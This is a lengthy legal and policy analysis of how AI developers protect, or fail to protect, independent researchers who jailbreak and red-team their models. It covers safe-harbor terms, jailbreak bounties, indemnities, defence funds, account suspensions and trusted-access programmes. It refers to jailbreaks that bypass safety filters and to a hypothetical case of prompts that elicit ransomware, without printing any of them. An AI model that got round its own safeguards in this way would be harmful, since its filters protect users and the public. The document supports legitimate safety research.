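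Meta's *Terms & conditions* contain all four of the 2024 commitments for security research. Meta promises not to sue or complain to the police if it decides that the researcher complied "in all respects". It also promises not to take legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations of its policy or terms, but doesn't say who decides which violations qualify. Meta also states that the terms authorise testing under the CFAA. This authorisation doesn't depend on Meta's decision about compliance, so a researcher who followed the rules could rely on it even if Meta claimed she hadn't.

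Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* also contain the four commitments, in almost the same words as GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and a researcher who asked first has a better chance of a favorable decision. Unlike the 2024 draft, the guidelines also protect researchers whose reports concern another company's service as well. Microsoft won't pass on the contents until that company has promised in writing not to take legal action over the report.

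The companies' limits on publication differ more than their rules on good faith. Google, whose slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", asks only for reasonable notice, as a condition of the reward. OpenAI sets its own staff a 90-day target, but missing it does not free the researcher to publish. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving its written confirmation. Microsoft requires researchers to wait for a fix, and those who set it a deadline lose the reward.

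For an ordinary security hole, these differences may amount to a few weeks. For a weakness that a developer can reduce but never remove, a rule that forbids publication until there is a fix could prevent the researcher from ever publishing. Under Microsoft's terms, a researcher who breaks the rule can lose the reward and her place in the programme. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, she can lose the presumption of good faith, and with it her protection from a lawsuit. The 2024 draft is better for researchers because it limits how long they must wait to publish.

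### Bounties by invitation

Developers that pay for jailbreaks mostly do so in closed programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted applicants get free access to a version of the model for authorised red teaming, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, though Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

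In a similar contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten of its biology and chemistry questions answered with a single jailbreak. Participants had to apply or be invited, and the non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. xAI (2025) has gone less far, saying in its risk management framework that it may let vetted users, such as outside safety auditors, get answers that its models would normally refuse.

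Selecting participants in advance makes sense for these tests, since a successful participant ends up with dangerous instructions. The confidentiality rules are harder to defend, because the public has good reason to know how many jailbreaks testers found and how long the developer took to fix them, and neither figure would help anyone make a weapon. A tester who needs the company's permission to share these figures is more like a contractor than an independent researcher.

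### Would a court hold a company to its promise?

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an independent tester, so courts have not had to enforce these promises. Under general contract law, a researcher who followed the rules would probably win most such cases, though the wording of the promise would affect how easily.

A published offer can become a contract when someone does what it asks. In the classic case, *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), an English court made a company pay the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed. Under a bounty policy, the researcher similarly follows the rules and reports what she finds, and in exchange the company gives up its right to sue. Microsoft calls its terms an agreement and treats submitting a flaw as acceptance, which leaves little doubt that they are meant to form a contract. A researcher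 who didn't know about the policy when she ran her tests is in a weaker position, because US courts have traditionally held that people can't accept an offer they have never heard of.

Sole discretion is a bigger obstacle, because if a company may keep or break its promise as it likes, the promise is illusory and there is no contract. Courts often make such a promise enforceable by requiring the company to use its discretion honestly. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California court refused to add that duty to a record company's express right not to market Tom Waits's recordings, because the company had given other things of value under the contract. The case for adding the duty is stronger when a company offers a safe harbor and promises little else. Even then, the researcher would have to show that the company didn't honestly believe she had acted in bad faith, which is much harder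 than showing that she acted in good faith.

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a company's promise even without a contract if the company should have expected people to act on it, someone did, and it would be unjust to let the company go back on it. The doctrine suits a researcher who ran her tests because of a company's policy and then received a letter from its lawyers. A dated copy of the policy, saved before she started, would help her show what it promised. The promise must also be clear, so Anthropic's invitation to send it jailbreaks is weaker support for such a claim than OpenAI's promise of safe harbor for research on model issues.

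**Authorisation.** A company's statement that research is authorised gives researchers a defence against the company's own claims under the CFAA and the DMCA's ban on bypassing locks, even if the statement isn't a contract, provided that the tests stayed within its limits. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft expressly authorise testing that follows their rules. Anthropic promises in its public policies only that it won't take legal action, which may not be enough if it decides that a researcher broke the rules.

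These defences can defeat a company's claim, but they rarely bring the researcher any money. Microsoft limits what she can recover for a breach of its bounty terms to $100, and xAI to $200, which is normally far less than her legal fees would be. Microsoft's terms do help her by giving either side only one year to bring most claims, compared with two years under the CFAA.

**Amendment and withdrawal.** Google can cancel its programme, and Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft can change their terms, at any time. Such changes mainly affect future research. If a company withdraws permission in June, a test the researcher ran in May was still authorised when she ran it, but she has to stop testing once she knows about the change.

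If a company claimed the power to change its promise retroactively, a court might find the promise illusory and refuse to enforce it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster could rewrite it at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. The rule helped the customer in that case, but it would hurt a researcher, who would lose the promise that protected her.

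Anthropic avoids most of this problem by applying the policy that was in force when a researcher disclosed a flaw. The rule doesn't clearly protect someone who has finished testing but not yet reported. That gap could matter, because companies do close programmes. Anthropic has stopped accepting submissions to an earlier disclosure programme on HackerOne, though it continued to process the reports it had already received. A researcher therefore has good reason to send the company a first report partway through a long study.

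## Should developers also pay researchers' legal costs and losses?

No leading AI developer publicly promises to pay a researcher's legal fees if someone other than the developer sues her over a test. A limited promise of that kind would be useful, especially to researchers without the support of a university or employer. But the company whose model she tested is poorly suited to run her defence, so a fund that several developers pay into would probably serve researchers better than separate indemnities.

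### How an indemnity works

A full indemnity combines a duty to defend with a duty to pay. California's rules on both matter most because OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's commercial terms specify California law for customers in the United States.

The duty to defend begins as soon as someone makes a claim. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a window supplier had promised to defend and indemnify the builder of a housing development in lawsuits over Weather Shield's work. Homeowners sued over leaking windows, among other defects. A jury found that Weather Shield had not been negligent, so it owed nothing towards the builder's settlement. The Supreme Court of California held that it still had to pay $131,274 towards the builder's legal fees, because the duty to defend did not depend on who won. A promise to reimburse fees afterwards is weaker, since the person sued has to find the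 money while the case is running.

The duty to pay covers the final settlement or judgment, and its wording affects when the researcher gets the money. Under the default rules in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person indemnified against "liability" can collect as soon as she becomes liable, while a person indemnified against "claims" or "damages" has to pay first. A doctoral student who owes $50,000 that she doesn't have therefore needs the word "liability" in her contract. The contract also needs to say plainly that it covers her own negligence, because courts read an ordinary indemnity strictly against anyone seeking that protection.

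Most indemnities cap what the company will pay and exclude certain kinds of claim or conduct. The researcher must notify the company promptly and cooperate. In return for paying, the company usually chooses the lawyers and decides whether to settle. If the company refuses a researcher's request to defend her and she loses, California's default rule stops it from arguing later that she should have won, provided she defended the case in good faith.

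Control over the settlement matters more to a researcher than to most customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can reject a settlement that requires an admission of wrongdoing or an "ongoing affirmative obligation". Suppose a photographer sues a researcher and offers to drop the case if the researcher takes down her report and never republishes it. Staying silent is arguably not an affirmative obligation, so if the researcher's indemnity used the same wording, she might be unable to refuse. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement would protect her better, because OpenAI needs the customer's consent to a settlement that impairs any of the customer's rights. The customer may not unreasonably withhold that consent.

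Collecting the money can also take a second lawsuit. The builder had to sue Weather Shield, and it recovered another $46,734 in fees for that suit only because the contract entitled it to them.

### What "supporting researchers" means

When HackerOne announced its AI safe harbor, it said that adopting companies commit to "supporting researchers if third parties pursue claims". The clause they adopt requires them only to make a researcher's good faith known on request, not to hire a lawyer or pay the researcher's bills.

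Such a statement can still help against a photographer's copyright claim, because it is evidence that the infringement was not wilful, which would lower the maximum statutory damages. It doesn't defeat the claim, because a person can infringe copyright in good faith. The researcher also still has to pay a lawyer to present it in court.

Policy documents have also confused safe harbor with indemnity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stated that the safe harbor requested in the 2024 open letter "would indemnify public interest safety research", repeating the loose wording of Longpre and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more precise. It asks developers for explicit permission to test and a commitment not to retaliate, and doesn't call either an indemnity.

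### Who else could bring a case

| Who | Example | Could an indemnity cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | A photographer sues over pictures reproduced in a report | Yes, both the defence and the damages |
| People whose data appears in an answer | A man sues because the report prints his telephone number, or a false accusation the model made against him | Yes for damages, but often not for a regulator's fine |
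| Cloud hosts | A company that rents out another firm's model sues over a breach of its own terms | Yes |
| Owners of connected tools | A bank sues because an AI agent entered its systems during a test | Yes, unless the researcher knew that the access was unlawful |
| The state | A prosecutor charges the researcher with computer misuse | Possibly her lawyers, but not her sentence and rarely a fine |

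California voids an agreement to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows, when doing it, that the act is unlawful. An agreement should still protect a researcher who honestly believes that printing three photographs is fair use, even if a court later disagrees. It might not protect one who keeps testing the bank's system after its lawyers have told her to stop. *Can someone be indemnified against an unlawful act?* (2016) explains that a company may, however, agree to cover an act already done, even if the person knew it was wrong, unless it was a felony. A developer could therefore agree afterward to cover a researcher even where a promise made in advance would have been void.

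Another California statute, Section 1668, voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for wilful injury or for breaking the law. The state's supreme court has held that the section applies to exemptions from liability but not to indemnities. A promise not to sue looks more like an exemption, so a court might refuse to enforce part of it. This is another reason for developers to authorise the research as well, since the promise would then have no unauthorised access to excuse.

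A contract between a developer and a researcher cannot stop the state from prosecuting the researcher. In 2019, two employees of the security company Coalfire, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, tested a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The state's court system had hired them to test five sites, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The county sheriff arrested them anyway, just after six law enforcement officials had told them they were free to go, according to Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). They faced felony charges, which prosecutors later reduced. The county settled their lawsuit for $600,000 in January 2026, more than six years after the arrest.

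Their case involved a building, but an AI tester could run into the same problem if a developer gives her permission and someone else complains. An indemnity could have covered the cost of a criminal defence, which companies often pay for their own directors, but it could not have prevented the arrest. Developers should not offer indemnity for tests whose output is itself a crime.

### Why developers should pay something

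Developers benefit from tests they don't pay for. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders help a company's own staff by finding flaws before those flaws cause major harm. A contractor who found the same flaw would charge for the work and could ask for an indemnity in the contract, while an independent tester has no fee or indemnity and bears the legal risk. But other companies also benefit from the publication of a jailbreak that works on their models, so it is not obvious that one developer should pay the whole cost.

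Few researchers could afford to defend themselves. The builder in *Crawford* ran up $375,069 in legal fees even though it settled before trial. Media Matters has spent millions of dollars on its fight with X. A researcher who can't pay to defend against a claim may withdraw her paper even if the claim is weak.

Large developers already make this kind of promise to their business customers. In 2023 Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI each announced protection against intellectual property claims over their AI products, as described in Proskauer's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content*. Under its current terms, Anthropic must defend paying customers against such claims and pay any judgment, without a cap, including in cases about its training data. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also set no cap on its promise for outputs. The current version, dated January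 2026, still includes an intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

A red teamer gets almost nothing from these promises. Anthropic covers only use that follows its terms, and excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs. OpenAI excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its safety features, which could describe most jailbreaks. It also excludes beta services, although new features are often the ones that most need testing. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that users of free versions generally have no cover. The promises also don't help a researcher who is sued over privacy or defamation.

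The comparison with customers shows that developers can price and manage open-ended legal risk, but not that they have accepted the risk of covering researchers. A researcher studying memorisation is trying to make the model reproduce someone else's photograph, which a customer writing advertisements hopes to avoid.

The business terms also require customers to indemnify the developer. An Anthropic API customer must defend the company against third-party claims related to the customer's prompts, or to any use that breaks the usage policy, and the usual limit on liability doesn't apply. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar uncapped clause. Researchers who switch from the consumer app to the API, for instance to avoid a ban on automated prompting, may not notice that they have taken on this obligation.

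HackerOne's safe harbor might not remove a researcher's duty to pay a company's legal bills. Companies that adopt the statement exempt researchers from any "restriction" in their terms that would interfere with the research, and this duty is not obviously a restriction. A developer unwilling to give researchers any money could at least stop asking them to indemnify it for good-faith work, which would cost it little and take one sentence to write.

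### Objections to an indemnity

People tend to take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. An indemnified researcher might publish 300 reproduced photographs when three would have proved her point. The developer could make her pay the first $2,000 of any claim and refuse to cover copying that the study didn't need. She would still risk her time, her reputation and, in some cases, prosecution. This objection justifies putting conditions on an indemnity, but not refusing to offer one.

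Without a cap, a developer could have to pay $150 million over a single published dataset of 1,000 registered songs, if a court awarded the maximum for wilful infringement. With a cap for each researcher and a yearly limit on all claims together, the developer would know in advance the most it could lose. For example, if it covered 200 projects a year, 2% of them led to a lawsuit, and it paid $250,000 each time, it would pay $1 million a year. The 2% is a guess, because there has been too little litigation against AI testers to estimate the real rate, but the yearly limit would hold even if the guess were wrong.

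Fraud is a more awkward problem. One person could "test" an image generator while an accomplice sues over the resulting picture, and the two could share the settlement. Paying lawyers directly and refusing to fund unapproved settlements would make this much less attractive. Someone caught stealing data could also claim to have been doing research. Asking researchers to file a short description of their project before they start would help, but someone other than the developer should hold the file, because a developer that read it could prepare for the research.

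I would give most weight to the objection that researchers would come to depend on the company they study.

 

In the photographer's lawsuit, the researcher's best argument may be that the model had memorised the pictures and that printing a few of them was the only way to prove it. A developer that is fighting other artists in court will not want lawyers it pays to make that argument. If the developer controls the case, it can choose a weaker defence, or settle by agreeing that the report will be withdrawn.

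California's default rule lets an indemnified person run her own defence if she chooses. The developers' customer terms give the company control instead, and a research indemnity should not copy them. California already requires liability insurers to pay for an independent lawyer when they have certain conflicts of interest with the people they insure. Even with her own lawyer, a researcher might soften her findings if she hopes for the company's help, so developers should publish terms that entitle researchers to payment rather than leave it to the company's discretion.

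### A worked example

In the earlier example, a researcher bypasses an image generator's filters and publishes a report with photographs from its training data, and both the developer and a photographer sue her. Suppose she wins the developer's lawsuit but has to pay her own lawyers $200,000, and she spends $300,000 defending the photographer's lawsuit before settling it for $50,000. The indemnity in this example covers only third-party claims and is capped at $250,000, including lawyers' fees.

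| Arrangement | Researcher's loss | Developer's payment towards it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $550,000 | $0 |
| Promise not to sue | $350,000 | $0 |
| Promise not to sue, plus the capped indemnity | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The developer's promise not to sue saves the researcher $200,000, and the developer gives up only a lawsuit it would have lost. She still faces the photographer's claim, which is the larger case at $350,000. The indemnity covers most of that, but legal fees use up the whole cap, so she has to pay the settlement herself. If the cap applied only to the settlement, the developer would pay the full $350,000. A researcher offered an indemnity should therefore check what counts towards the cap as carefully as its size.

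The same cap would be enough for a weaker claim. If a judge dismissed the photographer's case after $80,000 in legal fees, the developer would pay the full amount.

The table's figures also hold only if the researcher can pay her share, which is unlikely for a doctoral student who owes $350,000. She would probably take down the report long before she owed that much. If she kept fighting the case and went bankrupt, the photographer might never receive the $50,000, so an indemnity can also benefit the people a test harms.

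### Other ways to pay for a defence

The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a US nonprofit that started with money from Google, already pays for lawyers in computer security cases. Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023) reported that applicants must show financial need and prove that they acted in good faith. *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* (Ellis, 2026) says that the fund gives grants, that researchers choose their own lawyers, and that the board votes on every application. The fund can help when a researcher receives a threatening letter, before anyone has filed a lawsuit, and it can also help against the state.

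BusinessNow.mt's *American security research fund awards $20,000 grant to Maltese student hackers* reports that the fund gave $20,000 to a group from Malta. Three students and their lecturer had found security holes in FreeHour, a student timetable app, and told the company about them in 2022. They faced criminal charges until they received a presidential pardon in 2025. A grant of that size would cover only a fifteenth of the $300,000 defence in the example.

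The fund pays only for legal representation, so a researcher who loses a case still has to pay the damages herself. Its rules also refer to research that identifies and discloses vulnerabilities, so a study of racial bias or bad medical advice from an AI model may not qualify. The Justice Department's charging policy has the same gap.

Universities are a better source of legal protection for their own staff. Public universities in California, for example, generally have to defend employees in civil lawsuits over work within the scope of their jobs. A university might argue that breaking a developer's terms was outside that scope, so a researcher should get its written approval before she starts. Students who are not employees may have no such right. In the Maltese case, the student council offered the accused financial help, according to The Malta Independent's *KSU calls for urgent legislative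 reform to protect ethical hacking* (2024). Artists and hobbyists have no university to defend them, and a research grant doesn't necessarily provide legal protection. OpenSats' *RED Token Reimbursement*, a funding programme for security research, states that "funding is not authorization" and leaves legal compliance entirely to the researcher.

Insurance has some legal advantages over an indemnity. An insurer must defend even claims that the policy only potentially covers, and courts read unclear wording against the insurer. But insurers need a history of claims to set a price, and AI testing has hardly any. California also bars insurers from covering losses that the insured person caused wilfully, and an insurer could argue that this includes deliberately extracting someone's photographs. Insurance is therefore more realistic for a university or testing company that buys one policy for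 many people than for an individual researcher.

The cryptocurrency industry has tried a pooled fund. The Security Alliance's *Introducing the First Legal Defense Fund to Support Crypto Whitehats* announced a donation, funded by investment firms, the Ethereum Foundation and others, to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund. Only researchers who follow the alliance's safe harbor agreement can receive the money, as Dark Reading's *Legal Defense Fund Covers Crypto Hacks* explains. They must also meet the fund's usual conditions.

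AI developers could copy this arrangement with a few changes. They could contribute in proportion to their revenue, since they all benefit when someone finds a weakness that their models share. The fund would have to cover research into unwanted behaviour as well as security holes, and pay for settlements up to a cap as well as legal fees. Fixing contributions for several years would make it harder for a company to withdraw funding after a critical report. Some developers would refuse to join and still benefit from the research, as with any voluntary scheme. With an independent board, the fund could pay for a researcher's defence against one of its own contributors, which a developer's own indemnity could not sensibly cover.

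## Who decides what is good faith, and how can researchers keep their accounts?

An independent reviewer would usually judge good faith better than a company or a court, because a reviewer has no stake in the findings and can answer before the researcher acts. None of the leading AI developers publicly offers independent review. Even after a favourable ruling, a company that had promised only not to sue could still close the researcher's account. Protecting the account takes a separate promise, called a technical safe harbor. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic relax some of their models' safeguards for people they have vetted, but mostly for those who use the models to secure other software, and much less for researchers who test the models themselves.

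### Four ways to decide

| Who decides | Who bears the uncertainty | How a malicious user could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | The researcher, who may learn the answer only after the test | Deceive the company's staff, for example with a false university affiliation |
| Both sides, by common practice | Both, because AI testing has few settled customs | Steal data, file a tidy report, and cite whichever custom fits |
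| An independent reviewer | Both: the researcher waits for a ruling that the company can't overturn | Forge credentials, or pick the most lenient reviewer |
| A court, after the event | Mostly the researcher, who pays lawyers until the judgment | Work from abroad under a false name and never appear |

A company can quickly decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it already has the logs. But it has a reason to think badly of someone who is about to embarrass it. A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by asking first, though she has to reveal her plans to the company she is testing. Anthropic gives an email address for questions about whether a project fits its disclosure policy.

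HackerOne wants the company and the researcher to agree on what counts as good faith, and to look to best practice if they can't. This suits computer security, where people have settled many questions about disclosure over decades of argument, but AI researchers have settled few of them. HackerOne also names nobody to resolve a lasting dispute, so the company may win by default because it controls the researcher's account.

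An independent reviewer could be a university panel, a nonprofit or a clearing house for AI flaws. The company would have to give the reviewer its logs, or the reviewer would hear only the researcher's version. Neither side should choose the reviewer for a particular dispute, because a company would look for a strict reviewer and a fraudster would look for a lenient one.

Courts are the hardest to deceive, because they can order each side to produce documents and witnesses to testify under oath. Longpre and colleagues rely on this when they leave the judgment of good faith to courts, but an honest researcher may wait years for a ruling.

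### Publishing before the agreed date

Suppose a researcher finds prompts that reliably make a chatbot write working ransomware. She reports them on 1 March under a policy that gives the developer 90 days, until 30 May. She receives an automatic reply, writes twice more and hears nothing. On 15 April, she publishes the prompts, which still work, to warn the public.

If the company decided whether she acted in good faith, the researcher would probably lose under the rule Anthropic uses for security flaws, which forbids disclosure until the company has given written notice. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but its policy has no provision letting researchers publish if it misses that deadline. A developer that had ignored her report would also have an obvious reason to blame her for the result.

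Whether the researcher followed common practice depends on which practice the two sides consult. She waited 45 days after her first report before publishing, which is when the CERT Coordination Center normally publishes software flaws, even if no fix exists. But she also published working attack code, which CERT generally leaves out.

Standard forgiveness clauses also differ by one word. *Safe Harbor*, a free template on disclose.io, protects researchers from legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations" of a policy. Her violation was deliberate, so the template does not protect her. GitHub forgives "accidental or good faith violations", which could include hers.

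When Anthropic reports flaws in other organisations' software, it may extend its deadline if a fix is unusually complicated to deploy, and it typically shortens the deadline if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. By that standard, she would have a much better case for publishing early if she had evidence that criminals were already using the prompts.

The researcher could have asked **an independent reviewer** for a ruling in early April. The reviewer could have pressed the developer for a reply and let her publish a general warning if she withheld the prompts until 30 May. If she asked only after publishing, the reviewer would probably find that she meant well but broke a reasonable rule. The reviewer could then let her keep her protection if she took the prompts down for the remaining 45 days, although other people might have copied them by then.

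If a court decided, the outcome would depend on the policy's wording. Under general contract law, a party that prevents a condition from being met usually can't rely on the failure to meet it. If the policy had required the developer's consent to publish, the developer's silence would help the researcher. But this policy only required her to wait, and the developer's silence didn't prevent that. She could still argue that the tests were authorised, because she had finished them before she broke the rule on publication.

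She should have published a warning and the success rate in April, and withheld the prompts until the end of May. The independent reviewer is the most likely of the four to have told her so in time.

### Why a promise not to sue leaves the account exposed

A company has to go to court to make a researcher pay damages, but it can close her account on its own. At least four developers had suspended researchers by early 2024. HackerOne's standard promise for AI research doesn't mention accounts, though its waiver of terms lets a researcher argue that her jailbreak was not a breach. That argument may not help her, because some developers' terms allow them to suspend users without any breach.

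The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would have companies make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It contains four specific commitments:

- The company will not limit research because it may be against the company's interests.
- It will run an access programme in which independent reviewers assess research proposals openly and promptly.
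- It will offer a transparent appeal if it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers whom it has penalised for good-faith work.

A promise of "all reasonable efforts" is weaker than the same proposal's promise not to sue, which is unconditional for anyone who follows the rules. The difference is understandable, because a company files lawsuits deliberately but may suspend accounts automatically, and all filters make mistakes. Those mistakes make appeals and reinstatement the most important of the four commitments. The commitment about the company's interests is hard to enforce on its own, since a company that dislikes a study can always give another reason for stopping it.

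Reinstatement can also come too late. A researcher comparing a model's answers from month to month can't go back and collect the answers from the month she missed, and the developer may have changed or retired the model in the meantime.

### Letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers

AI developers face the difficulty that Facebook raised in 2018, of telling good-faith researchers from bad ones. Longpre and colleagues suggest two designs to deal with it. In one, another organisation vets researchers before they start:

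1. The developer agrees with a university, nonprofit or government body that it may approve researchers, and issues it with API keys, the codes that identify whose software is sending a prompt.
2. A researcher applies to that organisation instead of the developer.
3. If it approves her, she runs her tests with one of its keys.
4. The developer can trace any misuse to the key, and the organisation answers for it.

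Having partners check applicants saves the developer work and prevents it from rejecting critics. Longpre and colleagues wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data, to help assemble the partners. They suggested including international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, because a developer that chose all the partners itself could leave out its critics.

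Their precedent is a University of Michigan archive that vets researchers who want to use data on Meta's users. The data come from a study in which academics and Meta employees examined how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. The archive shows that a large company will let a university decide which other researchers can use such data. It is weaker evidence that those researchers become independent, since Meta influenced what the archive contains. Michael Wagner, whom the project had engaged as an outside observer, called the original collaboration "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023.

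An AI intermediary would also take on a different risk from the Michigan archive. People who use the archive analyse existing data, so the main danger is that they reveal something about a user. People who test a chatbot make it produce new material, some of which could be dangerous. The proposal would make the organisation responsible for misuse, but it doesn't specify whether the organisation would have to pay damages or only lose its keys. A cautious university might respond by approving only low-risk work, such as bias studies.

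Revoking a shared key could also cut off everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) recommends that a research programme with many members apply through a single account and distribute the credits itself. Anthropic acts when an organisation's prompts break its usage policy too often. One red teamer could therefore put the access of everyone on a shared account at risk, including colleagues who had never attempted a jailbreak. Separate keys for each project would let the developer suspend one without stopping the rest.

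This design works only for the API, so a researcher who wants to test the ordinary ChatGPT app would still need a consumer account. Someone without an employer, such as the artist Reid Southen, would have to find an organisation willing to take responsibility for a stranger.

### Reviewing suspensions afterwards

The other design leaves the decision with the company but makes it follow published criteria. Longpre and colleagues sketch a version that begins with registration:

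1. Before testing, the researcher files a form with her API key, proof of her affiliation, the names of her colleagues, a timeline, and the forbidden topics she intends to cover.
2. She reports any flaws through the same system, so that the company can match them to the form.
3. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff look for a form. If there is none, they may suspend her.
4. If there is one, they check whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether her prompts fit the plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
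5. If she passes and the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but must give its reasons to her institution or supervisor.
6. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a set time such as 30 days. The company can also ask her department whether it stands by her work.

A criminal could copy a researcher's prompts, but would find it harder to produce a plan filed weeks earlier and a department head who confirms it. The main drawback is that the company learns what the researcher intends to test, and could fix only the examples she listed rather than the general problem. To limit this, an outside body could hold the plans and release one only when the company flags the researcher's account.

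Requiring affiliation with a recognised institution is harder to justify. Longpre and colleagues praise the Knight Institute for basing protection on researchers' conduct instead of their credentials, but this version of their proposal would exclude Southen, one of their co-authors. A company could instead accept a record of earlier published tests, or a reference from someone who had worked with the applicant.

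The researcher who published her ransomware prompts early would meet the criteria for affiliation and fit with her plan, but not for disclosure, because she gave the company too little notice. Under the sketch, the company could suspend her, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the company's silence excused her. Thirty days is a long time to lose an account over a mistake, so unless her tests are dangerous, the company should let her continue testing at a reduced rate during the appeal.

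### What developers offered in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic run two kinds of programme that are easy to confuse. Research programmes give researchers free credits but don't change the rules they must follow. Trusted-access programmes relax some of a model's refusals for approved users, mainly in cybersecurity.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Usage policy still applies |
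| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Usage policy still applies; no reasons for rejections |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Individuals and organisations for the Blue tier; organisations for Red | Fewer refusals in security work; specialised models in Red | Identity checks; only systems the user owns or may test |
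| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Individuals and organisations for the lowest of three tiers; organisations for the others | Fewer blocked requests in security work | Identity checks; data retention, with some exemptions |
| OpenAI life science access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on biology that could also be misused | Biosafety checks and monitoring |

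OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that the company reviews applications every three months and that successful applicants receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. A researcher who narrowly misses one round could therefore wait more than four months. If research has led to a ban that the researcher believes was an error, the FAQ advises her to appeal through OpenAI's help centre, but it doesn't promise to reinstate her if the work was in good faith.

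Anthropic is more direct about the risk. When people ask how to keep a red-teaming account from being flagged, it tells them that the programme gives no exemption and that its staff will act when violations reach a certain rate. Almost every prompt in a jailbreak study may be a violation, so a careful red teamer can have a higher violation rate than someone who occasionally uses the model for crime.

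Anthropic offers red teamers two alternatives. They can apply to its jailbreak bounty, which has confidentiality rules, or they can seek an exemption if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account accordingly. The exemption is close to a technical safe harbor, but it is available only to people with a contact inside the company.

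OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. They can apply only for the Blue tier, which keeps the normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier, which relaxes those safeguards.

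Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes its most capable models in every tier. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission, requires Red Team Access, which is limited to organisations and up to 75 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier, which is meant for testing systems such as power grids.

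Developers relax their limits less outside cybersecurity. OpenAI gives approved life science institutions more detailed answers but still blocks anything connected with making weapons. Applicants have to go through their OpenAI account representative.

None of this gives researchers permission to test the model. Daybreak is for work on systems that the user owns or has permission to examine, and both companies say their usage policies still apply. Accounts with relaxed safeguards are also unsuitable for many safety studies. For example, a researcher who wants to know how easily an ordinary customer can obtain ransomware has to work under the same safeguards as that customer.

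The programmes can also restrict publication. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to look for security flaws in software. Quartz (2026) reported that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards.

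Users have little recourse if a company withdraws their access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, though people it has turned down can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of its own technical error. It apologised but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have to reinstate good-faith researchers they had wrongly cut off.

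### Favouritism and the case for vetting

In 2024 the charge of favouritism rested largely on researchers' impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators of its employees is stronger evidence, because it is a written rule. The exemption has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and an employee can easily vouch for a researcher they know. But employees are unlikely to choose the company's harshest critics as collaborators. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers just as well without that bias.

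Companies also have real security reasons for vetting researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The same request could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into it. If the prompt can't reveal the purpose, the company has to consider who the user is. Anthropic has listed what it considers when turning organisations away, including whether it can confirm who they are, whether a government could compel them to hand over access, and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. None of these factors concerns what an applicant has published about Anthropic.

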